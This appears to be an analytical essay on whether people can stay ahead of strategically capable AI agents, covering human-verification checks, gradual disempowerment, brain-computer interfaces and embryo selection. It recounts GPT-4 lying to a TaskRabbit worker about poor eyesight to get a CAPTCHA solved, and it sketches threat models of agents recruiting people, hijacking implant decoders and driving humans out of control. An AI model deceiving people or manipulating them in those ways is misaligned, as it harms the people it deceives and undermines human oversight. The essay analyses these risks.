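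### Checks that a user is human

Many institutions rely more on detecting AI agents than on forbidding them. Websites have long asked visitors to solve picture puzzles that were easy for people but hard for programs. Modern AI can solve many of these puzzles, and even older AI could ask people for help. In a test before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the model messaged a real worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, and asked him to solve one. When the worker asked whether he was talking to a robot, the model replied that it had poor eyesight. The testers carried out some of the steps for the model, so the test did not show that GPT-4 could have managed alone.

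Stronger checks tie an account to a body or a document. A bank may ask for a passport and a live video, and World, a company Sam Altman co-founded, scans irises to give each person a single digital credential. Such checks can establish that a real person enrolled, but not that the same person controls the account a month later, because that person can lend it, sell it or let an agent use it. Stricter checks also exclude more of the people who have no passport or don't want a company to scan their eyes.

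These weaknesses matter less if an agent needs many accounts. If each person can have only one account, an agent that needs 1,000 accounts would have to recruit 1,000 people. If each recruit independently had a 1% chance of reporting the scheme, the chance that nobody did would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. With ten recruits, it would be about 90%. So these checks are better at stopping an agent from posing as many people than at stopping it from acting through a few loyal people.

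Businesses may not want strict checks that every visitor is human. A shop that blocked all programs would lose customers who shop through AI assistants, and The Straits Times quotes an analyst who warns that brands already suffer when these assistants leave them out. Businesses might do better to check whom an agent represents, but that would require the registration system that Hadfield and Koh find missing.

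### Handing over decisions that no AI tried to take

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control even if no AI system ever sought power. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to offer something in return. If AI could do the work more cheaply, institutions would depend less on people and have less reason to respond to them.

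Each step towards relying on AI could look sensible. A firm that replaces a slow committee with an AI system gains on its competitors, who then have to do the same. A government that collects most of its taxes from AI companies has more reason to listen to them and less reason to fear a strike. Changes in one area also weaken the defences in another, since voters who might have demanded new laws may also get their news and political arguments from AI systems.

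Hadfield and Koh describe an extreme version of this worry, a mathematical model by Ely and Szentes (2023) in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some machines have a fault that makes them copy themselves too quickly, and buyers can't reliably tell them from the others. In every stable outcome of the model, the faulty machines take over and human consumption falls to zero, although no machine plans this. The model assumes that machines can reproduce without human help, which today's machines cannot do.

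There are small signs that people hand responsibility to AI without being asked. A study by the consultancy BCG looked at companies that present AI tools as employees, sometimes listing them on the organisation chart. Fortune (2026) reports that people who worked with these "employees" felt able to shift accountability from themselves to the software. This might turn an approval step into a formality, though it isn't the loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

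One reply is that people could do more with AI that works for them than the argument implies. If AI systems did what their owners wanted, a voter could ask hers whether a new law would leave her worse off, and millions of voters could use theirs to organise against it. People would also still own companies and vote, so they could tax AI firms and share the proceeds. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that firms have good reasons to keep control of systems that make expensive mistakes, and Luna's accounts support this.

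The reply is strong as long as AI is unreliable or people are alert. It weakens as AI improves, because keeping a person in charge then costs more. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Zhong (2025) of a decision that passes through several hands. Each decision-maker may correct an error or introduce a new one, and the best person to put last is the one with the highest ratio of

chance of correcting an error / chance of introducing one.

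Suppose a manager corrects 30% of errors and an AI corrects 60%, and each spoils 5% of the decisions that were right. The ratio of the correction rate to the spoiling rate is 6 for the manager and 12 for the AI, so the AI should go last. If the first draft is wrong half the time, the final decision is wrong in about 18% of cases when the AI has the last word and about 20% when the manager does. These numbers are invented, but they show that human control can add few mistakes at first. A firm might accept an extra 1.5 mistakes in every 100 decisions to keep a person responsible. If the AI later corrected 95% of errors and spoiled only 1% of good decisions, the error rate would be about 3% with the AI last and 7% with the manager last, so a firm that kept the manager last would make more than twice as many mistakes as a rival that didn't.

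A single firm in a competitive market may be unable to bear that cost for long. A legislature can impose it on every firm at once, as California did with dismissals. The two presidents could make a similar promise about nuclear weapons because each wanted the other to be bound too. Such rules are much harder to apply to the thousands of ordinary decisions about prices, suppliers and schedules that make up most of a firm's strategy, partly because no regulator could check who really made them.

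## Brain-computer interfaces

Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) might make a person better at deciding, while a rule that she must make a decision only keeps her in charge. benwr named BCIs as an exception to strategy-stealing, and Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, has promoted them as a way for people to keep up with AI. An implant could put people ahead only if it greatly helped healthy people and AI agents couldn't get the same benefit another way.

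### From electrodes to words

When a person tries to move a finger, neurons in her motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls voluntary movement, produce a pattern of electrical pulses. They can still do so after an injury or disease has stopped the signal from reaching her hand. A BCI that reads from the brain uses this pattern in four steps:

1. Electrodes in the brain pick up the pulses. Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads thinner than a hair, according to MeteoWeb's *Neuralink ottiene il via libera della FDA per lo studio clinico decisivo* (2026). A robot inserts the threads because they are delicate and have to miss the blood vessels.
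2. The implant sends the signals to a computer.
3. A decoder estimates what the person is trying to do. It is a program that has learned from earlier recordings which patterns go with which movements.
4. The computer carries out the command, for example by moving a cursor, typing a letter or speaking a word. The person sees or hears the result and can correct it.

In a typing trial by the academic research group BrainGate, two paralysed people attempted 30 different finger movements, each representing a key on an ordinary keyboard, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *An experimental brain implant allows people with paralysis to type their thoughts*. A language model then corrected the letters. The participants could calibrate the system by attempting as few as 30 sentences, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis*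 (2026).

Other devices write to the brain by stimulating it electrically. Doctors use stimulation to treat epilepsy and Parkinson's disease, and researchers have used it to give people a sense of touch through a robotic arm, which improved their control of the arm. Some of these devices are closed-loop, meaning they also record brain activity and stimulate the brain only when the recording shows a particular state, such as the start of a seizure.

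### What the trials have achieved

Neuralink implanted its first participant in January 2024. It had implanted 12 people by September 2025, according to Fox News' *Elon Musk shares plan to mass-produce brain implants for paralysis, neurological disease*, and more than 30 by November 2026. The number of users has grown more slowly than Musk suggested when he announced that "high-volume" production would begin in 2026.

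On 25 November 2026, Neuralink said that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, the kind of study a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. The participants will be people with severe paralysis from ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, notes that the company did not give the number of participants or an end date, and that permission for a trial is not approval of the implant. According to unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026), participants should be in the trial for about 24 months, and the FDA may then need another 12 to 18 months to review an application.

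Researchers often measure a BCI's speed in bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question, so a user who picks the right square out of 1,024 each second conveys 10 bits per second (2¹⁰ = 1,024). According to Neuralink figures cited in Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), able-bodied people using a mouse manage 8 to 10 bits per second, and one participant, Nick, passed 10 within his first week. Other participants typed up to 40 words per minute by imagining finger movements. In October 2026, Neuralink reported a record of 11.32 bits per second after training its decoders on 50,000 hours of brain recordings. The new decoders also worked for weeks without recalibration.

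In the BrainGate trial, the faster participant typed 22 words per minute and got 1.6% of the words wrong, about the same error rate as an able-bodied typist. An earlier academic implant that decodes attempted speech reached 62 words per minute in 2023. Neuralink is aiming for 140 words per minute, roughly the speed of conversation, in a trial for people who have lost their speech.

Safety is harder to judge from so few people. Some of the threads in Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, pulled back within weeks of surgery, which left fewer working electrodes. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), the company changed its methods and says the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants and the device has caused no serious adverse events. These are the company's own statements, and most of the volunteers have had their implants for less than two years.

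Paradromics, a competitor, claims a much higher speed in *Think Fast*, over 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, but it measured this in sheep. Its researchers played sequences of tones to the sheep and identified the tones from activity in the auditory cortex, which handles hearing. The sheep weren't trying to communicate anything, so the result shows how much information the device can record but is weak evidence of how fast a person could use it. Paradromics also says its device is 100 to 200 times faster than Synchron's, which has electrodes inside a blood vessel instead of in the brain tissue. That would put Synchron's device at about 1 bit per second, though the figure comes from a rival.

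Armed forces are interested in brain-computer interfaces for healthy users. The American examples in Kamienski's *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface* are mostly devices that monitor the brain from outside the skull. The US Air Force has worked with the company Neurable on headphones that track attention, and Aptima is developing a helmet to monitor helicopter pilots. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has supported projects suggesting that closed-loop devices may help regulate mental health and improve memory. A helmet that detects when a pilot is overloaded might prevent a crash, but none of these projects tested whether a device made a healthy commander better at strategy.

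### Restoring a function and adding one

Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down for ten years, went back to studying neuroscience after he received his implant. A speed of 40 words per minute is an enormous gain for someone who can't use their hands, but it would probably be slower than typing for a healthy office worker. Zimmer (2024) reports that 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish study typed an average of 51 words per minute.

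The faster BrainGate participant, who was paralysed by a spinal cord injury, reached 22 words per minute but could still speak, and so could have dictated to an ordinary computer several times faster. The trial was worthwhile because the same method helped the other participant, who could not speak, but it gives a healthy person no reason to have brain surgery.

Contrary Research reports that Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for cognitive or physical enhancement once the technology proves consistently safe. Until someone tests an implant in healthy people, the case for enhancement has to rest on arguments about what currently limits their abilities.

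### Ten bits per second

Musk thinks the limit is the connection between the brain and the computer. "You just can't communicate through your fingers," he said in 2018. Zheng and Meister (2024) argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that the limit is mostly in the brain itself. They estimate from measurements of many human activities that behaviour carries about 10 bits per second.

Their simplest example is a very fast typist, who copies 120 words per minute, or two per second. A word has about five characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is

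2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

The calculation ignores how hard the typist hits each key, because that doesn't change the text. If she has to type random letters, which she can't predict, she slows down a lot.

People take in information slowly even when they hardly have to move. Zheng and Meister looked at people who study a Rubik's Cube, put on a blindfold and then solve it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A record holder studied the cube for 5.5 seconds, which works out to 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who learned 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in only 4.9 bits per second.

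The same calculation can be applied to BCIs if we count one bit per character:

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---:|---:|
| BrainGate typing, faster participant | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink typing, best participants | 40 | 3.3 |
| Average typist | 51 | 4.3 |
| Speech implant from 2023 | 62 | 5.2 |
| Very fast typist | 120 | 10.0 |
| Neuralink's target for speech | 140 | 11.7 |
| Spoken presentation | 160 | 13.3 |

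Neuralink's figure of 11.32 bits per second comes from moving a cursor to targets and is calculated differently from typing speed, so it doesn't mean its users write as fast as the best typists.

The senses are much faster. The light-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, of which the typist uses about 10. Zheng and Meister don't know why the brain discards so much, but they note that people seem to do demanding mental work one step at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves in sequence. If they are right, more electrodes would let a computer record brain activity in more detail but wouldn't speed up thought. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second and suggest that he could use a telephone instead of electrodes.

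### How firm is the limit?

The estimate of 10 bits per second depends on what one counts. Zheng and Meister's own table gives 39 bits per second for speech in 17 languages and 28 to 45 for reading. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) explains part of the difference, citing about 39 bits per second for speech measured by its sounds and about 13 for speech measured by its words. The limit could therefore be three or four times higher than 10, which would matter to a BCI designer but is still tiny compared with what a computer can send.

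Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, objected that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble. He told Zimmer that including them would give a vastly higher rate, but he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Strategy consists largely of conscious tasks, so his objection does little to support Musk's case.

Matt Angle of Paradromics argues in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that a BCI may have to record a great deal of brain activity to recover a slow stream of decisions. Similarly, a camera needs many more pixels to read a number plate than the plate has characters. This is a good reason to build implants with more electrodes, which Angle has a commercial interest in doing. But he accepts that people probably make decisions at no more than about 50 bits per second.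 He also calculates that describing the rough posture of 14 groups of joints ten times a second would take about 465 bits per second, so the body can already express more than the mind seems to use.

The most serious gap in the evidence is that every measurement comes from people using their natural bodies. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) allows that the brain might contain a faster stream of plans that no one has been able to measure, but doubts that it is faster by several orders of magnitude, partly because the brain evolved to control a body. Mammals' brains vary several thousandfold in volume, yet their main electrical rhythms have stayed very similar, perhaps because their muscles work at similar speeds. This is suggestive, but settling the question will require better implants.

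Bits also don't measure how good a decision is. Angle jokes that Hamlet spends a soliloquy on a one-bit choice. A board's vote on a merger also carries one bit, though it may follow six months of work. The estimate therefore doesn't prove that people are poor strategists, but it suggests that speeding up the vote would gain the company very little.

### Could an implant keep people competitive?

Musk has said that Neuralink's long-term purpose is to let people be "symbiotic with AI". On 30 October 2026 he predicted that its implant would outpace the fastest human speech and typing within a few years. Neuralink has published no date or figure for this, but it plans to increase the implant's electrodes from about 1,000 to 3,000.

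The argument is most plausible for people who direct AI systems. Human review held back releases in the GitHub study, and a manager who could instruct and correct her AI systems faster might remove some of that delay. How much she gained would depend on how much of her day she spends getting words into a computer. If that share is p, and an implant makes it s times faster, the same work takes

(1 − p) + p/s

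of the original time. Suppose she spends a fifth of her day typing and the implant triples her speed. The work then takes about 87% as long, so she gets through 15% more of it. Even an instant connection would raise her output by only 25%. She could get most of the benefit today by dictating at 160 words per minute instead of typing at 51.

An implant would help its user even less when she deals with other people, since they can't listen any faster than before. Zheng and Meister estimate that people follow speech at about 13 bits per second. The best human groups spend much of their time talking to each other.

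Improving thought itself would be more useful than speeding up speech. A device that kept a negotiator alert through the night or helped her remember what each side had promised could improve her decisions. Jiang expects that stimulation may speed up learning by giving better feedback, but not that it could install a skill at once. A pianist's skill, for example, depends on her own hands, hearing and years of corrected mistakes, so copying her brain activity into someone else would not be enough to transfer it. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract ideas into the brain, which would help a strategist more than a physical skill would.

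Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that this will happen in time. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer their own question with "No." They make three main points:

- Screens already get information into the brain well, because people are good at reading. To beat a screen, an implant would have to do more than deliver the words. It would have to connect new knowledge to what the person already believes and can do.
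- Scientists are still far from decoding the "data format" in which the brain holds thoughts and experience.
- If an implant let a person control ten computers at once, an AI could control a million, and do it ten thousand times faster.

The first point fits the measurements. People read at 28 to 45 bits per second and usually type at less than 10, so they already take in information faster than they produce it. The second is a judgement about current science that a breakthrough could overturn, but the trials so far mostly decode attempted movement and speech, which is far from decoding what someone knows about a competitor.

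The numbers in the third point are illustrative, and the point depends on what the computers are doing. A person doesn't need to control a million computers herself if AI systems will do it for her. But she can't understand a million decisions, and an implant that leaves her thinking about one thing at a time won't change that.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare enhanced humans to a cyborg horse built with 1908 technology to race against the Model T. People could eventually build such a horse, but not before the car. They are comparing enhanced humans with superintelligence under unrestrained AI progress, whereas benwr's threshold is an agent only slightly better than the best human groups. A modest enhancement could matter for a while near that threshold, or for longer if governments slowed AI down. Yudkowsky and Soares still want people to pursue human enhancement, because smarter people might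 find a way out of the problem without outcompeting AI.

### Three ways an AI could share the benefit

An AI agent cannot use a brain implant as a person does, but it could have a functional equivalent, gain indirect access through someone with an implant, or operate inside the implant's software. Each would affect people's lead over AI differently.

AI agents can already run code and change files directly, which is functionally equivalent to the faster connection to computers that an implant would give people. People would still gain from an implant, while agents would gain nothing new. But people would be catching up where agents are already better, and a connection as fast as an agent's would not by itself put them ahead.

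The gain would disappear if developers matched each improvement in implants with one in AI. If a memory implant helped people keep track of their alliances, a developer might give an agent a better system of records, and the gap between them would stay the same. Yudkowsky and Soares also raise the possibility that a partial understanding of the brain's data format might give AI researchers ideas before biologists could finish using it. In that case, the implants would help AI as well as people, and perhaps help AI first.

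Indirect access, through hiring people with implants, would do less to cancel the advantage, at least at first. An agent gains from such a hire only if the implant improves something the agent needs a person for. It might want a negotiator with an excellent memory who can meet people face to face, but it has no use for someone who can operate a computer quickly. If 100 negotiators had such implants and five worked for the agent, its opponents would still have the other 95. To cancel their advantage by numbers alone, the agent would have to recruit about as many as they did. A single recruit could do more damage if she already worked for the other side and had access to its plans.

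The implant's software is the most worrying route, because the decoder is itself a learned model. In the BrainGate system, a language model determines the final version of what the user typed. An error rate of 1.6% means about four wrong words in a 250-word message. If those errors are random, the user can usually spot or tolerate them. A hostile agent that controlled the decoder could choose which four words to change, and omitting a single "not" could reverse the meaning of a sentence.

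Such an agent might also learn things the user never meant to communicate. Jiang notes that a high-bandwidth BCI could detect words a person is considering, actions she is about to cancel, and emotions she has not expressed. That information would be very valuable to an opponent in a negotiation. Predicting individual people is one of the strategic skills on benwr's list, so an agent that could read the recordings would gain more than the user did.

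Devices that stimulate the brain could also influence a user's decisions without his knowledge. Kamienski compares a closed-loop device to autocorrect, which sometimes changes the meaning of a message before the writer notices. A soldier might feel in control even though the device had narrowed the options he considered. Kamienski thinks these devices can't implant goals, and today's devices are nowhere near able to steer someone's strategy. If future devices could, an agent that controlled an opponent's device could use it against that opponent.

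Using AI in a decoder does not by itself lead to any of this. A small model that only matches brain signals to finger movements does not make plans, and an AI agent does not control it just because both use the same method. Humans keep their advantage if the people who build and update the software can keep intruders out. But that advantage becomes less distinctively human as the model does more of the work. If a user writes quickly because a language model completes her sentences, much of the gain comes from the language model, which an AI agent can use without an implant.

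Users could protect themselves by confirming each message before the computer sends it. Jiang argues that they need to do this anyway, since a decoded thought counts as someone's statement only if she has chosen to express it. But a user who checks every message can send them only as fast as she can read and approve them, however fast the implant becomes.

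## Genetic enhancement and the time it needs

The other exception benwr named in *Not all capabilities will be created equal* is genetic enhancement, which has no software for an intruder to alter. Parents would select or edit an embryo's genes, and any ability the child gained would be her own. But the methods now sold have small and uncertain effects, and the children will take about twenty years to grow up.

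### How embryo selection works

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos, and parents can use a genetic test to decide which one to implant. For traits such as height or intelligence, the test produces a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny associations between thousands of genetic variants and the trait. Suppose three variants add 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 IQ points per copy. An embryo with two copies of the first, none of the second and one of the third scores 0.7.

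Researchers estimate these weights from the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* explains that part of a score's accuracy comes from its correlation with a person's ancestry, or with her parents' genes and hence the home they provided. Embryos from one couple share their ancestry and their parents, so this part of the score doesn't help the couple choose among them.

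Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, model the gain, meaning how much higher the top-scoring embryo should come out than the average embryo from the same couple. Their model implies that the average gain is

m × r × σ / √2.

σ is the standard deviation of the trait, which is 15 points for IQ, and r is the correlation between the score and the trait, so r² is the share of the variation that the score explains. We divide by √2 because siblings have half as much genetic variance among them as the whole population. m is the average number of standard deviations by which the best of n random draws from a bell curve exceeds the mean. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten.

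The score that Karavani and colleagues used in 2019 explained 4.3% of the variation in IQ, so its correlation with IQ (r) was about 0.21. With five embryos, a typical number for one IVF cycle, the gain is 1.16 × 0.21 × 15 / 1.41, or about 2.6 IQ points, compared with about 2.5 in their simulations.

Each additional embryo adds less to the gain than the one before. Going from ten embryos to 1,000 raises m from 1.54 to 3.24, which about doubles the gain. (A rougher formula in the paper, 0.77 × σ × r × √(ln n), gives a factor of 1.7.) Improving the score helps more, since explaining four times as much of the variation would double the gain with no extra embryos.

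### From 2.5 points to 14

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following 50 years. According to Karavani and colleagues, Shulman and Bostrom assumed that a genetic score could capture everything heritable about intelligence, which no score could do then or can do now.

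Companies now claim much larger gains than the 2019 estimate. In September 2026, the American start-up Nucleus Genomics advertised a model that could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points", according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). The 14 points are the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Parents who didn't select would get an average embryo rather than the worst one, so the company's own paper puts the gain from selection at half the gap, about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five.

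Nucleus reports that its score explains about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability between siblings. With that figure, the formula gives almost exactly the gains Nucleus claims, so the disagreement is mostly about how well the score predicts cognitive ability. The table applies the same formula to several estimates.

| Score | Variation explained | Gain, best of 5 | Gain, best of 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
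| Score available in 2019 | 4.3% | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Ceiling estimated from a 2022 study of siblings | 14% | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Nucleus's claim in 2026 | 19% | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| All common variants | 33% | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Half of all variation, for illustration | 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 |

The 14% ceiling comes from *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critique written before Nucleus launched its model. It notes that 6 IQ points is less than the average difference between the same person's scores on two tests taken a month apart. The 33% estimate comes from *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, which also estimates a limit of about 9 points for the best of ten embryos.

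Nucleus's claim may be compatible with the critic's ceiling, even though it appears to exceed it. Nucleus tested its score on UK Biobank, a large British health study whose reasoning test has 13 questions and takes a few minutes. People's results on such a short test vary a lot by chance, which hides part of the connection between genes and ability, so Nucleus corrected for this. Without the correction, the 19% would be about 12%, based on a published estimate of the test's reliability (0.19 × 0.61). The correction is reasonable because parents care about ability rather than scores on one short test, but it makes the claimed gain depend on how noisy the test is.

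Herasight, a competitor, also screens embryos for IQ, as Stein (2026) reports in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*. Its score works almost 90% as well within families as between them, according to Aporia's *A new polygenic score for intelligence*, so most of its accuracy does not come from differences between homes. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), the study behind the score, used 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank. Its results imply a gain of 5.8 IQ points from choosing among ten embryos, or 7.4 after correcting for the noisy test. Herasight kept its method secret, so outsiders can't fully check the accuracy, though the study reached similar conclusions with a score built from public data.

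These results make the 2019 estimate look out of date. A gain of 5 to 7 points from ten embryos now seems plausible for parents of European ancestry, whose DNA makes up most of the data. The gain would be smaller for other parents. Many couples get only two or three viable embryos per cycle, according to Exame's *QI antes do nascimento?* (2026). With two embryos, even Nucleus's claimed accuracy would add only 2.6 points.

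### An average gain and an individual child

Selection that gains 7 points on average can still miss the cleverest embryo. Karavani and colleagues studied 28 large families with grown children, using height because genetic scores predicted it better than they predicted IQ. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families, and was shorter than the sibling average in five.

They also worked out an optimistic case for IQ, with average parents, ten embryos and a genetic score that explains 15% of the variation. The selected child would have an expected IQ of about 106, with a 95% range of 88 to 125 and about a one in four chance of scoring below the population average.

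This helps explain why an advertising watchdog objected to Nucleus's claims a week before the September launch. The watchdog found that the company had not shown it could identify the embryo with the highest IQ, and recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could. Nucleus said it would appeal. In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine had concluded that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening at all, Freedom Bunker reports. *Foretelling the Future* notes that most of the evidence comes from models instead of clinical outcomes. Testing the IQ predictions directly would mean waiting until the selected children were old enough to take an IQ test.

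Selecting for intelligence might also bring unwanted traits. Karavani and colleagues warned that variants associated with higher IQ were also associated with autism and anorexia. Herasight's study found no increase in autistic symptoms among children with higher scores. This is somewhat reassuring, but those children were only nine or ten.

### Repeated selection and editing

Selecting once can only find the best of the embryos a couple happens to produce. *Iterated embryo selection* describes a way to go further, which Shulman first proposed in 2009:

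1. Test a batch of embryos and select those with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat, and implant an embryo only after the last round.

Each round is equivalent to a human generation of selection, without the wait for children to grow up. If every round added 7 points, five rounds would add 35, or more than two standard deviations. The total would probably be lower, because each round uses up some of the variation that the next one needs. The score might also become less reliable with each round. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* discusses an analysis of cognitive ability in which the effects of variants in children correlated at −0.59 with the effects associated with the same variants in their parents. The critique suggests that the cause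 may be confounding that nobody yet understands. The resulting error might be small after one round of selection but large after five.

According to *Iterated embryo selection*, the main technical obstacle is the second step, making eggs and sperm from human stem cells. A safe method would have to avoid introducing harmful mutations while the cells multiply in the lab. Public opinion is another obstacle, since surveys found that only 13% to 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Approval of IVF was similarly low before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, but rose sharply afterwards.

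Editing would change an embryo's DNA directly, so it wouldn't be limited to the variants the parents could pass on. But intelligence depends on thousands of variants, so an editor would have to make many changes. If each edit added 0.2 points (an invented figure), a gain of 15 points would take 75 successful edits. A polygenic score can use markers that people tend to inherit together with the variants that affect intelligence, but an editor would have to find and change the variants themselves.

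Every edit could also damage another part of the genome, and the child might pass that damage on. Scientists could instead edit the stem cells that produce sperm, but a commenter on *Methods for strong human germline engineering* warns that this risks cancer, because cells that multiply faster than their healthy neighbours are already close to being cancerous.

Laws are strictest on embryo editing. China imprisoned the scientist who created the first gene-edited babies, and in 2015 the US Congress began using spending bills to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Rules on embryo selection vary more. As of 2019, according to Karavani and colleagues, much of Europe allowed genetic testing of embryos only where the risk of serious disease was high, and China and Israel did not allow selection for traits. The United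 States had no such restriction, and Exame still describes its rules as permissive.

### From test scores to strategy

Even a reliable gain of 7 IQ points would be weak evidence of a gain in strategic capacity. The chief executives in Barak and Edelman's Swedish data scored the equivalent of nearly 13 IQ points above average. Selection might provide a little over half that advantage, but most men who score as high as a chief executive never run a large firm.

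Herasight's study also compared siblings' incomes, which allows a more direct estimate. A polygenic score one standard deviation higher was associated with a family income about 0.10 standard deviations higher. The best of ten embryos should have a score about 1.1 standard deviations above its siblings' average (1.54 / √2), so we would expect an income about 0.11 standard deviations higher. Income is a poor measure of strategic skill, but it depends partly on dealing with other people, which a reasoning test doesn't measure.

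The best groups recruit people of extreme ability, and a small rise in a population's average can greatly increase their number. If average IQ rose by 7 points and the spread stayed the same, about four times as many people would score above 145. But only 2.8% of American babies born in 2024 came from IVF. If every couple using IVF had ten embryos and chose the one with the highest score, the number of people in that cohort above 145 would rise by about 9%, assuming that these couples' children would otherwise have been average as a group. A general staff could find that many extra candidates by recruiting a little more widely. Their usefulness would still depend on how well they worked together, which none of these genetic studies measured.

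An AI agent that wanted indirect access to enhanced people wouldn't need to know who had been selected as an embryo, because it could look for talent as any employer does.

### Twenty years against the forecasts

A child conceived in 2027 and born in 2028 will turn 20 in 2048 and 25 in 2053. She won't be old enough to be president of the United States until 2063. The chief executives and statesmen benwr has in mind usually have decades of adult experience.

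In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, updated their predictions for when there would be an automated coder, an AI system that could replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI developer. One of them gave a median date of mid-2028 and another gave mid-2030. At about the same time, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AGI would arrive, defining it as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

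| Forecast | Median date | Age of a child born in 2028 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Automated coder, earlier forecast | mid-2028 | under 1 |
| Automated coder, later forecast | mid-2030 | about 2 |
| AGI, superforecasters | 2047 | about 19 |
| AGI, experts | 2050 | about 22 |

The dates for AGI are conditional on it arriving before 2100. The experts gave that a median probability of 80%, so their answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

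A strategically superhuman agent is different from both milestones. An automated coder might be very bad at building a coalition. A strategically superhuman agent could arrive before AGI, since it would not have to outperform professionals in every occupation. It could also arrive later, because outperforming most professionals individually is easier than outperforming a well-run organisation that uses AI itself.

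If the threshold comes soon after an automated coder is developed, a child conceived in 2027 will be too young to affect the outcome. If it comes around 2050, that child might be a promising graduate student. Selection could help people stay ahead only if the threshold came well after 2050, and by then AI developers would have had more than twenty years to improve their systems.

The more powerful methods would take even longer. Suppose scientists learned to make safe human eggs and sperm from stem cells in 2035 and then spent five years on repeated selection. A child conceived in 2040 and born in 2041 would turn 25 in 2066. A cautious regulator might also want to follow the first few children for years before allowing more.

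### Enhancement as a help

Yudkowsky and Soares's case for enhancing people does not depend on outcompeting AI, but they warn on the If Anyone Builds It website that enhancement is no substitute for halting AI research.

If AI development halted, people would no longer have to improve faster than AI does. They would only have to become good enough to solve a particular problem, such as how to build an AI system whose goals are reliably compatible with human interests. Having only a few exceptionally able people would matter less, because one researcher who finds a solution can publish it for everyone to use. Even a few hundred might then be worth having.

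The halt would have to last more than 25 years, because researchers selected as embryos in 2027 would start their careers around 2053. Governments would have to keep the agreement in force throughout, probably through many changes of leadership. Ordinary researchers could also work on the problem during those years, and they might solve it before the first selected children finished school.

Enhanced people might also work on making AI more capable. The same talents are useful for both kinds of research, and AI companies can pay well. If the halt ended early or some country ignored it, a more able generation could bring a strategically superhuman agent closer.
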